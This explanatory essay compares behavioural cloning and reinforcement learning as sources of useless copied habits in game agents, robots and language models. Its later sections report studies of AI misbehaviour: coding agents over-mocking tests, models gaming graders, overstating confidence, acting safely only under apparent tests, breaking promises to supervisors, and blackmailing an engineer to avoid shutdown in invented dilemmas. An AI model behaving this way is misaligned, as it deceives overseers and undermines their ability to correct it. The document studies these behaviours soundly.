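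Models learn to write "wait" almost entirely from the demonstrations they are trained on. OLMo-3 wrote it 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after its first stage of training and 4.03 times after the next, whose data included reasoning traces. Of 14 models that didn't use the word before their developers trained them on such traces, 13 used it afterwards. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, opened its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

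Models can also do well without the word "wait". Kou and colleagues looked at 18 models that rarely or never used it before reinforcement learning improved them. The models' scores on a maths test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and 17 of them still hardly used the word. They may have checked their steps in some other way, so the result is better evidence that they didn't need the word than that they didn't need to check.

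### Copied style and missing knowledge

Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. The small copies sounded enough like ChatGPT to impress human raters, but their factual accuracy barely improved. *Securing Large Language Models* (2024) cites the study as evidence that their problem solving lagged behind too. The copies had learned ChatGPT's tone best, and a rater who doesn't know the answer to a question can judge only how the reply sounds.

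Later distillation achieved much more. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 17,000 traces by DeepSeek-R1. The trained model solved 17 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, up from 5 before training. Its score on a programming test rose from 48.9% to 57.0%. Style can't explain these gains, since only correct answers and working code earned credit.

The training improved the model's method but not its knowledge. Its score on MMLU fell from 74.1% to 73.0%, and its score on school maths problems in several languages fell from 42.3% to 33.7%. On a set of olympiad problems, Li and colleagues also found that training helped models about as much as giving their untrained versions 2 to 16 attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was correct. So the traces probably helped the models do regularly what they could already do sometimes. Llama-3.1-8B,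 which solved fewer than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, gained very little from the same traces.

Copying may have worked for maths but failed for facts about obscure people because a capable student model can work out why each step of a solution follows from the steps before it, but can't work out an obscure fact from the question. The student models were also much stronger by 2025, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

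Cloning confident answers can teach a model to make things up. Suppose writers demonstrate answering questions about the birth years of little-known people, which they remember. Like the chess master, they use information that the student model lacks. The student has learned only that such people were probably born between 1850 and 1949. For a new name, it minimizes its expected loss by giving each of those hundred years a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6. The writers never say "I don't know", so putting half its probability on that answer would leave 0.5% for each year and raise the loss to 5.3. The training therefore rewards the student for always naming a year, although it will be right only about once in a hundred times.

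Adding "I don't know" answers helps only if they are given to questions the student can't answer correctly. If the writers happened not to know a fifth of the birth years, the student would learn to answer "I don't know" about a fifth of the time, including for people whose birth years it could have given correctly.

Li and colleagues' fully corrupted traces are an extreme version of this experiment. The text before a random digit doesn't help predict it, so the student could learn only to write some digit wherever the demonstrations had one. The starting model could do the calculations, but training on random digits reduced its average score from 54.2% to 2.7%. The comparison is imperfect because random digits are mostly false while a writer's facts are true, so a student that memorised the facts would at least have learned something.

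### Habits in generated code

Language models learn to program from human code, and users often complain that the models write tests that don't test anything and add exception handling (code that catches errors while a program is running) where no such error can occur. Both habits would fit the pattern of the wall against flying enemies, but studies of generated code only partly support the complaints.

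Studies of exception handling in model-written code often find too little of it. *From Misuse to Mastery* (2023) describes a manual review of ChatGPT's code for 92 tasks, in which 81 had incomplete exception handling. The review also found try-catch, the usual statement for handling exceptions, in places where it didn't belong. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) compared code from several open models with human solutions. About 3% of the human solutions handled exceptions explicitly, and the models' rates were also low, so there was no sign that the models generally overused exception handling.

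The same study scored how closely a model's use of exception handling matched the human code. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 0.8 and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B scored 0.25. The larger model may have learned better where exception handling belongs, but the base rate is 3%, so both scores depend on a small share of the programs. Both models are also small by today's standards and wrote short solutions, so their results are weak evidence about current agents that edit large projects, where a cautious habit has more opportunities to spread.

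People write some of the same needless code that models do. *A Taxonomy of Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Python Code* (2025) lists patterns such as a redundant "else" after a branch that has already ended the function. It concludes that the inefficiencies in generated code resemble those in human code overall. A model that adds a useless "else" may therefore be copying a human habit accurately, much as AlphaStar did when it cleared away scenery that only a person could click on by accident.

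The most direct recent evidence of a habit more common in machines concerns mocks, which stand in for parts of a program during a test. A test of a shop's payment system should replace the connection to the bank, so that no real money moves. If it also replaces the function that calculates the price, the test will pass even when the price is wrong. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) examined changes to real software projects and found that coding agents, AI systems that edit programs on their own, were more likely than other contributors to add mocks to tests and used a narrower range of stand-ins.

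The study suggests that agents may be overusing mocks, though it offers this as only one possible interpretation. It also suggests that tests with mocks are easier to generate but worse at checking how the parts of a program work together. A higher rate alone doesn't show that the extra mocks are useless. An agent may have no access to the bank's test server, or it may be working on parts of a program that need more mocks. One could check by putting a bug into the function under test and running the test again. A test that still passes has the form of a test without its function. Doing this with tests written by agents and by people for the same functions would show how often each group writes such tests, which counting mocks doesn't measure.

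### When the copied form becomes a method

Copying a habit such as re-checking answers can help a model even if the habit doesn't do what it seems to do. Kang and colleagues made six versions of a set of correct maths reasoning traces, cutting the traces off after the first answer in one version, the second in the next, and so on up to the sixth. Each version had 28 million tokens, so those with more re-checks covered fewer problems. Two models scored an average of 4.05 percentage points higher when trained on the longest traces than when trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and correcting them afterwards for only 0.3.

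The students had copied the re-checks but improved at something other than re-checking. Kang and colleagues argue that they improved because a trace with many re-checks shows several ways to solve the same problem. If that is right, re-checks that seem to do nothing in the teacher's trace can still help the student learn.

The strongest evidence that imitation can lead to a working method comes from mathematics. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a line that only looks like mathematics fails the check. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification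 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Claude had no finished proof to imitate, because none existed.

This shows that a system that starts by copying human text can go beyond copying its surface. The system may still produce a lot of empty form along the way. A proof checker rejects invalid steps but accepts unnecessary ones, and it doesn't check the reasoning that led to the proof, where a model could write "wait" a thousand times to no effect. And because Claude was trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, we can't tell from the proof how much it could have done with imitation alone.

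## Does reinforcement learning remove copied habits that serve no purpose?

Reinforcement learning sometimes removes copied habits that serve no purpose, such as building a wall that keeps nobody out, because they should earn no reward. OLMo-3, for example, learned to write "wait" more selectively. But the reward usually goes to a whole attempt, which may contain hundreds of habits, and training can compare only the attempts that the policy makes, so a useless habit can survive in several ways.

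### Changing the rules after training

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training directly in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that handles text and images, some initial training by imitation. Then they continued with either reinforcement learning or more supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is behavioural cloning of written answers.

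In one task, the model has to combine the values of four playing cards into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included this rule. With a king, a queen and two twos, 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 makes 24 under the training rule. Under the new rule, adding the same cards gives 29, and one correct answer is 13 + 12 − 2/2.

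The other task is to follow written directions through real city streets. The model gave its turns as compass directions in training and had to switch to relative directions, such as "left" and "slightly right", in the test. The table shows the results under the changed rules. The figures for the street task count single steps, not whole routes.

| Task | Before further training | After more imitation | After reinforcement learning |
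|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Streets, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Streets, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

More imitation training made the model worse at every task. Its 1.3% score on the street task is lower than random guessing among the allowed turns would achieve, so the model was probably still answering in compass directions. Reinforcement learning improved all four scores, although 15% is still poor for the card task. On the street task, it raised accuracy to 91.8% per step. If errors are independent, the model would complete a ten-step route about 43% of the time, compared with 12% before reinforcement learning.

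Chu and colleagues still needed to train the model by imitation first, to make its output format stable enough for reinforcement learning to work.

A later paper, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), looks for the cause in the training data and proposes to close the gap by filtering the demonstrations. It also points out that fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers can sometimes match or beat reinforcement learning. The data explanation is plausible because reinforcement learning in effect chooses its own data. When a model's attempts at a problem all succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns mostly from problems it solves some of the time. If filtered demonstrations work equally well, the reward itself matters less than Chu and colleagues' title suggests.

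### A chess model that stopped announcing checkmate

Chess offers a clearer example of a tactic used where it serves no purpose. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-14B to imitate 12,002 examples, each with a position, a strong move and a written explanation. The model copied the layout of the explanations perfectly, but only 38% of its moves were legal, and in 28 of 100 test positions it announced a checkmate that wasn't there.

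Kshirsagar also trained a version that replaced the first two sections of the explanation with four silent steps, which are internal signals that the model does not output as text. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning.

| Training | Legal moves | Matches the chess engine's best move | False checkmates in 100 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, written reasoning | 38% | 9% | 28 |
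| The same, then reinforcement learning | 52% | 10% | 0 |
| Imitation, partly silent reasoning | 48% | 10% | 19 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 61% | 9% | 0 |

The false checkmate announcements were formulaic. On a scale where identical texts score 1, false checkmate explanations for different boards had an average similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.27 for explanations of ordinary moves. In two unrelated positions, the model wrote that the king had no escape and that a rook "delivers a perpetual check", which is a way to draw a game and not a checkmate.

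Reinforcement learning removed the script because it was expensive. An illegal move, an unreadable answer or a false checkmate scored −1. Any other legal move scored

$$e^{-c/120}$$

where *c* is how much worse the move is than the engine's best, in hundredths of a pawn. The best move therefore scores 1, a move that loses a pawn scores 0.43, and one that loses the queen scores almost 0. Replacing a false checkmate with even a terrible legal move gains at least a full point.

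The best move earned nearly one point more reward than a terrible one, but the model rarely played it. No version matched the engine's choice more often than random legal moves would, which is about 10% of the time. This measure wouldn't show a shift from terrible moves to mediocre ones. Kshirsagar attributes the plateau to gaps in the pretrained model's understanding of chess. Training compared four attempts at each position, so it could reinforce a good move only if at least one attempt contained one.

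We also can't tell whether the model learned what a checkmate is, because none of the 100 test positions was a real checkmate. A model that had stopped using the word would get the same perfect score. In a rerun on 1,000 positions, the partly silent version produced five false checkmates and 56.7% legal moves, which suggests that the 61% was slightly high by chance.

The silent steps survived reinforcement learning without serving a function. When Kshirsagar replaced them with the same fixed signal for every board, the share of legal moves didn't change, either before or after reinforcement learning. The model couldn't have dropped the steps, because the design required four of them, but it could have learned to use them and apparently didn't.

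### How a useless habit earns credit

Kshirsagar used GRPO, now the standard way to train language models on answers that software can check. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt *i* gets the score

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

where *r* stands for the rewards of the attempts in the group. Every token in the attempt then becomes more or less likely in proportion to that one number. Nothing in the formula separates the step that solved the problem from the ones that happened to be nearby.

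Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and four succeed. Each success earns a reward of 1 and each failure earns 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success a score of +1 and each failure a score of −1. In five of the attempts, the model writes "let me double-check" and then checks nothing.

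| | Successes (+1 each) | Failures (−1 each) |
|---|---|---|
| With the empty check | 3 | 2 |
| Without it | 1 | 2 |

The habit collects 3 − 2 = +1 and becomes more likely, although it contributed nothing. The attempts without it don't alter the result. If the model writes the phrase with probability *p*, and *x* is 1 in attempts with the phrase and 0 in the others, the push on the phrase's log-odds is

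$$\sum_i A_i(x_i-p)=\sum_i A_ix_i-p\sum_i A_i=1-0$$

because the eight scores add up to zero.

Psychologists call an animal's behaviour superstitious when the animal repeats it because a reward happened to follow it. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) creates these conditions with two copies of a model. The first copy receives a reward 90% of the time when it gives a target answer and 10% of the time otherwise. The second copy receives whatever reward the first received on the same attempt, regardless of its own answer. Both copies also receive a small penalty for one particular opening choice. The second copy can therefore learn to avoid the penalty, but any reward that follows its other choices is coincidental. The two copies came to answer differently.

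If a habit has no effect on success, it should turn up in failures as often as in successes, so reinforcement learning's average push on it over many batches is zero. This is the best argument that reinforcement learning doesn't build up superstitions, and it is correct, but an average push of zero doesn't remove a habit either. If a policy copied a pointless check from its demonstrations, reinforcement learning gives it no consistent push to drop the check.

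Slightly harmful habits also disappear slowly. Suppose a habit appears in half of all attempts, about half of the attempts succeed, and the habit lowers the chance of success by one percentage point. The expected push on the habit is about −0.035 per batch of eight attempts, while chance typically moves the push by 1.3 in either direction. The effect of the harm grows in proportion to the number of batches, while the effect of chance grows only with the square root of that number, so the two become equal in size after about 1,400 batches. By then, a completely neutral habit will typically have drifted just as far, up or down.

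Drift slows as a habit becomes universal. If the empty check appears in all eight attempts and four succeed, its push is 4 − 4 = 0, even if the check caused the four failures. No attempt skips the check, so the policy can't learn that skipping it works better. Habits found in nearly every demonstration are therefore the hardest for reinforcement learning to correct, unless the designers force the policy to explore.

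### Why the human version keeps its lead

A copied habit can also grow because it is part of something useful. Suppose a cloned StarCraft policy builds the usual human wall in 60% of games, including one building that does nothing. In another 10% it uses a cheaper defence that works equally well, and in 30% it builds no defence and loses. The average reward is 0.7. With exact updates, the push on each option is

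$$p(a)\,\bigl(r(a)-0.7\bigr)$$

which gives 0.18 for the human wall and 0.03 for the cheaper defence. The human wall gets six times the push because the policy already preferred it, and the unnecessary building comes along with it. The LessWrong post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this pattern rich-get-richer and argues that the solution a model ends up with can depend heavily on the strategies it starts from. A wall without the extra building would have to appear often enough, and save enough money, for training to notice the difference.

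Habits can also be linked inside the network because they share its parameters, so a change that makes a good action more likely will usually affect other actions. Kshirsagar found that two or three patterns of change accounted for most of reinforcement learning's update to each part of the chess model; the average effective rank was 2.5 out of a possible 32. We would expect this if behaviours change in groups, but it doesn't prove that a useless habit changed along with a useful one.

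Designers often add a penalty for moving away from the imitated policy, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar. Kshirsagar's version is a penalty on the divergence from a frozen copy, with a weight β of 0.02. For a single choice between using a habit and leaving it out, the policy that best balances reward against this kind of penalty satisfies

$$\text{new odds}=\text{cloned odds}\times e^{-d/\beta}$$

where *d* is how much the habit lowers the chance of success. Take a habit that the cloned policy shows half the time, with β at 0.02 and a reward of 1 for success.

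| Cost of the habit | How often it remains |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| 1 percentage point | 38% |
| 5 percentage points | 8% |

The penalty helps by stopping a neutral habit from drifting above its rate in the demonstrations, but it pulls the habit back to that rate, not to zero. AlphaStar's habit of clearing away scenery belongs in the top row of the table.

### When reward teaches the surface rule

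Reinforcement learning, like imitation, can create habits that serve no purpose. Shah and colleagues give a simple example. Their agent moves around a grid, gaining 1 point for each apple and losing 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step games, when monsters are almost always around, and then let it play for 200 steps.

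The agent trained on short games had often destroyed all the monsters by the end of the opening, but it kept collecting shields and left apples uncollected. Agents trained on 100-step games had experienced a world without monsters, and once the last monster was gone, they picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random. Both kinds of agent had the same well-designed reward, but in the short games, collecting useless shields never lost the agent much reward.

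The agent that followed its partner around the coloured spheres learned the same way. Shah and colleagues took it from an earlier project, whose designers had trained it by rewarding each correct next sphere and penalising each wrong one. The order was new in every episode. Often an expert bot visited the spheres correctly, then disappeared at a random moment, so the agent had to remember the order and continue alone. Following the bot helps the agent avoid penalties. Four spheres, for example, can be visited in 24 orders, and an agent that searches for the right one by itself is penalised for its wrong guesses.

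The agent was not rewarded for following, although an additional training signal taught it to predict where its partner was. The agent learned to follow because following worked every time the expert was there. When the researchers swapped in the partner that took a wrong order, the trained agent finished with a score far below zero, while an agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

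The agent could observe its penalties, but in training it had never needed to use them to judge its partner. An agent that always follows its partner and one that follows only while the rewards stay positive would have behaved identically whenever the expert was present. Reward measures what a tactic achieves, but, like the cloning loss, only in situations that occur in training. The designers suggested training with a wider range of partners, presumably including some bad enough that following them blindly would not be rewarded.

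When several rules fit an agent's training, we can partly predict which one it will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) examined more than 100 training pipelines, in which agents learned one or more tasks in sequence, and tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive how the agents' behaviour carries over to new environments. A visible, moving partner is presumably more salient than a running total of past rewards.

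Language models pick up such rules too. In four controlled environments, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) found that models learned to copy text that scored well on automatic measures, to overstate their confidence that an answer was correct, and to behave safely only in situations that looked like tests. Some shortcuts became harder to remove once learned. In some cases, the ordinary performance score stayed level or rose while the shortcut spread, so a rising reward curve is weak evidence that a model is losing habits that serve no purpose.

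### Learning what the grader wants

A model trained on many tasks can learn the more general rule of working out what the grader (the process that scores its answers) will reward and then doing that. As long as the grader rewards the right thing, such a model is indistinguishable from one that cares about the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart by changing what the model believes about its grader.

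Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same task. Each had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but it couldn't finish the task without that tool.

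The models were two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a run that trained capabilities only, without any safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

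Like the score for purpose in the StarCraft tests, the difference measures how much behaviour depends on one belief that the researchers set by hand. The late checkpoint's behaviour depended strongly on a purpose, but that purpose was to satisfy the grader. Over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while preferences between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little. The same method gave 33 points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its tests.

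This is different from a narrow trick. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the example of a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped and may never consider what the grader rewards. The model did not copy this trick from anyone, but it resembles AlphaStar at the ramp more than it resembles the late o3 checkpoint, because it would keep skipping tests even where skipping earned nothing.

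The o3 result may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat it during a training course, using Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. One course project with a different model doesn't refute the finding, but it is useful evidence because anyone can inspect Olmo 3's training. It suggests that some reinforcement learning on checkable answers doesn't change this tendency.

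### Does more varied training help?

The agents with the shields and the bad partner needed more varied training, but variety may make things worse for a model that has learned to please its grader. The post *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes this kind of reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the toy model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training was diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common, which researchers can use to test such arguments quantitatively.

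Suppose training has 12 rounds, and each round doubles the odds of every strategy that succeeds in it. A local trick works in only one environment. A general strategy works in all of them but starts out a thousand times rarer than any one trick. If all 12 rounds take place in the same environment, the odds of both the local trick and the general strategy double 12 times, so the general strategy stays a thousand times rarer. If each round takes place in a different environment with its own local trick, the odds of each trick double once, while those of the general strategy double 12 times. The general strategy then gains a factor of 2¹¹, or 2,048, over each trick and ends up about twice as common as any one of them.

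The same arithmetic can also favor a good general strategy. Asking what a tactic is for, and dropping it when it no longer serves that purpose, works across environments, so it should gain from variety too. That probably explains part of what Chu and colleagues saw, and it is a good reason to vary the training. But doing whatever the grader rewards gains just as much. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding more situations can't separate the two strategies if the model correctly predicts what the grader will reward in each situation. Only cases in which the grader rewards the wrong thing would show the difference, and in those cases the training pushes the model towards the wrong thing.

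How much this matters depends on the grader. In StarCraft, the only way to score well is to win the game, and a program that checks the legality of chess moves is about as hard to exploit. Graders for software tasks are easier to exploit. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, a model added useless text-processing code to a program because a hidden grading file checked for it. Someone reading the finished program might well mistake that code for a habit copied from people.

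## Can a learner be taught what a tactic is for?

A learner could try to work out the expert's goal from the recordings, instead of copying the recorded actions or training on a reward for winning. Human experts can also point out what they were looking at when they acted, or write down why they acted as they did.

### Working out the goal

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the expert's behaviour and looks for a reward *r* under which that behaviour is nearly optimal:

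$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Bigl[\sum_t r_t\Bigr]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_t r_t\Bigr]-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every policy }\pi$$

The learner then practises, using ordinary reinforcement learning, until it earns as much of that reward as it can.

Suppose the method correctly infers that experts lose a point for every enemy that gets into their base. Experts always build a wall by putting three buildings on the same three squares. One learner builds the whole wall a square further back, and another places two buildings correctly but misplaces the third.

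| Wall | Buildings placed as the experts place them | Enemies that get in, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, one square further back | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| With a gap | 2 of 3 | 10 |

Cloning favours the wall with the gap because that wall matches more of the experts' actions, while the inferred reward is higher for the closed wall and penalises raising the depots too late. The penalty comes within seconds of the mistake, so the learner can trace it to the wall much more easily than AlphaStar could trace a lost game to a wall.

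One common way to find the reward is to write it as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of enemies in the base. The learner practises with the current weights, and the method then compares its behaviour with the expert's and changes each weight:

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\eta\,\bigl(\bar\phi_i^{\,\text{expert}}-\bar\phi_i^{\,\text{policy}}\bigr)$$

Here φ̄ is the average amount of feature *i* that the expert or the policy collects, and η sets the size of the change. In the brake-light example, the expert brakes for pedestrians, but the policy that waits for the light never does. The weight on braking for pedestrians therefore rises until the policy brakes for them too. GAIL, the method that held up when de Haan and colleagues added the previous action, makes a similar comparison.

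Because the policy's own actions control the brake light, practice shows that the light is a bad cue. But a StarCraft player can't change the terrain from snow to desert. In the two-map example, let *a* be the reward for a wall against an attack on foot, *b* the reward for a wall on snow, and *c* the penalty for building a wall.

| Situation | Net reward for a wall | Experts' choice |
|---|---|---|
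| Snow, attack on foot | *a* + *b* − *c* | Wall |
| Desert, attack by air | −*c* | No wall |
| Snow, attack by air | *b* − *c* | Not recorded |
| Desert, attack on foot | *a* − *c* | Not recorded |

The recordings can determine *c* and the sum *a* + *b*, but not *a* and *b* separately. In the widely used maximum-entropy version of the method, the net reward equals the log-odds of building a wall. If the learner gives the experts' choices a probability of 0.95, then *c* is 2.94 and *a* + *b* is 5.89. A learner that assigns the whole sum to *a* builds a wall against aircraft on snow 5% of the time, compared with 95% if it assigns the whole sum to *b* and 50% if it splits the sum evenly. All three rewards fit the recordings equally well. Even a reward of zero for everything satisfies the definition, since it makes every policy optimal.

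The designers could leave snow out of the list of features, but they would then be supplying part of the answer themselves. A network that learns its reward from images of the game gets the snow as input along with everything else. Reinforcement learning also searches for whatever scores highest under the learned reward, which may be a situation no expert visited, where the reward is wrong.

### Marking what matters

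Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, warn that the assumptions behind causal methods often cannot be tested with the available data. An expert who can state the right assumption may therefore be more useful than additional recordings.

*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for people to show a robot which things influenced their actions. In its running example, a robot learns to pick up a coffee cup. If a bowl always stands next to the cup in the demonstrations, the robot may learn to reach for the place beside the bowl.

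A linear model shows how this happens. Let each row of Z hold the robot's inputs at one moment, and let U be the person's actions, so that U = ZW\* for some true weights W\*. If the cup and the bowl always move together, there are other weights V, not all zero, for which ZV = 0. Then

$$Z(W^*+V)=ZW^*+ZV=U$$

and the weights W\* + V reproduce every demonstration exactly. Once the bowl and the cup move separately, the new inputs Z′ give Z′V ≠ 0, and the robot's action is wrong by exactly that amount.

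For example, let *c* and *b* now be how far the cup and the bowl have moved from their usual places, in centimetres. The person reaches for *c*. The robot reaches for

$$(1-v)\,c+v\,b$$

which equals *c* for any *v* as long as the two objects move together. Least squares with the smallest possible weights, a standard way to choose among equally good fits, sets *v* to ½. If somebody then moves the cup 20 centimetres and leaves the bowl behind, the gripper stops 10 centimetres short.

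Dai and colleagues write as though any correlation between inputs had this effect, but the correlation has to be exact. In a world without noise, one demonstration with the bowl out of place would be enough to set *v* to zero. Real demonstrations are noisy, and the typical error in *v* is then about

$$\frac{\sigma}{s\sqrt N}$$

where σ is the size of the person's own errors, *s* is how far the bowl typically strays from its place beside the cup, and N is the number of demonstrations. With σ at 1 centimetre, *s* at half a centimetre and 20 demonstrations, the error in *v* is about 0.45, which makes the gripper miss by 9 centimetres when the cup moves 20. If the bowl had strayed by 5 centimetres instead, the miss would be 0.9 centimetres. Getting the same accuracy with the tidier table would take 2,000 demonstrations.

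Dai and colleagues also argue that the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but their model doesn't support this. In the model, every weight has the same variance however many inputs there are, so the total error grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

Users tell the robot about the cup directly by attaching small patterned markers, which a camera can locate, to the objects that matter and by saying what they are doing, for instance "pick up the cup". Software finds the marked and mentioned objects in the recorded images and blacks out the rest. The policy learns from these images, and part of its internal summary of the scene has to match the markers' positions. Another network then learns to produce the same summary from complete images, so the robot needs no markers or speech when it works alone. De Haan and colleagues had to find the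 relevant inputs by trying subsets, whereas here a person identifies them in a few seconds.

Dai and colleagues first tested the method in simulation. The robot had to pick up a red block that stood on the left or right of the table in every demonstration. With 120 demonstrations, it almost always picked up the block from the middle, where the five comparison methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. Some of this gain may come from extra data. The robot also received images of the block in other positions, labeled with the block's location but not with a demonstrated action, and plain cloning cannot use such images.

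The researchers then gave ten people five minutes with each method to teach a real robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. They pooled the demonstrations and trained each method on about seven minutes' worth.

| | Actions alone | With markers and speech |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations per person in five minutes | About 11 | About 9 |
| Demonstrations used for training | 15 | 13 |
| Success | About 40% | Over 77% |
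| Failed to pick up the cup | 48% | 15% |

Each success rate is based on 27 attempts, one for each of nine table arrangements in each of three training runs. Most of the difference came at the first step, even though the cup was always in the same place and only the machine and the clutter moved. The clutter may have disrupted the cloned policy, as Dai and colleagues suggest, or training with the markers may have helped the other policy locate the cup more precisely. A test without clutter would distinguish between these explanations.

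Showing a learner which objects matter isn't always enough. One comparison method, Task-VIOLA, received cut-out images of the right objects but succeeded in less than 15% of attempts on each of the other four real tasks. It also received the full image, so it could still pick up misleading cues, and its object detector often failed when the gripper touched something.

The method depends on users identifying the right objects, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a user may forget an essential one or mention an irrelevant one. Forgetting is probably worse, because the software then blacks out something that influenced the user's actions. If a user waits for a light on the coffee machine but never mentions the machine, the light is missing from the learner's input, and more demonstrations won't restore it.

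A marker also identifies an object without showing what to do about it. If StarCraft players marked the enemy army but not the ground, a learner would have good reason to prefer the rule about foot soldiers to the rule about snow, but it could still leave a gap in the wall.

### Giving reasons

A demonstration on the snow map covers only one of the four rows in the table of maps and attacks, while the sentence "walls stop soldiers, but aircraft fly over them" covers them all. To use that sentence, a learner has to connect the words with what happens in the game. A language model may be able to do this from its earlier training, but a network that has seen only replays can't.

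AI companies have begun to rely on explanations when they train models to behave well. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic replaced a list of standalone principles for its model Claude with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) similarly aims for models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help its models learn the spec's values and will share results later.

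In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared training a model on reasons with training it on actions. They used invented dilemmas in which a model works on its own and can achieve its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved.

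| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model does nothing wrong | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with reasoning about ethics and values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In both sets of about 30 million tokens, the model always did the right thing. The researchers got the better answers by telling the model that wrote them to think carefully about matters such as honesty and human oversight, and they removed this instruction before training. They tried several instructions and the 3% comes from the best one, so a fresh test might give a slightly higher figure, but the gap between 15% and 3% is large.

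The advice in the last row worked even though the person, not the model, faced the dilemma. As part of producing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%. The answers were already meant to follow the constitution before the rewriting, so having advice in the training data wasn't enough. But rewriting may have changed what the answers recommended as well as the reasons they gave, so this tests the effect of reasons less directly than the comparison of 15% with 3%.

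Kutasov and colleagues also found that training directly on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the misbehaviour rate on that test, but not on a wider set of automated checks. The model trained on advice had the best overall misbehaviour score on an older version of those checks. This favours training on reasons, though the advice also covered situations different from the dilemmas, and that variety may explain part of the result.

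Reasons also help with a much simpler task. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to rate conversations, using either ratings alone or ratings followed by written explanations. Explanations lowered the prediction error in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality that they tried. To test the model on unfamiliar material, they trained it to rate how natural replies sounded in each of six collections and tested it on the other five. Explanations lowered the error in 27 of the 30 pairings. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) found that models trained with reasons did better on new language tasks than models trained on answers alone, especially if the models were small.

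But good behaviour also seems able to carry over to new situations without training on written explanations. OpenAI used a small share of a model's reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits and kept the rest standard. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models* reports improvements on 44 of 53 evaluations. The two companies used different models and tests, so their results don't show which approach generalises further.

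### Are the reasons copied too?

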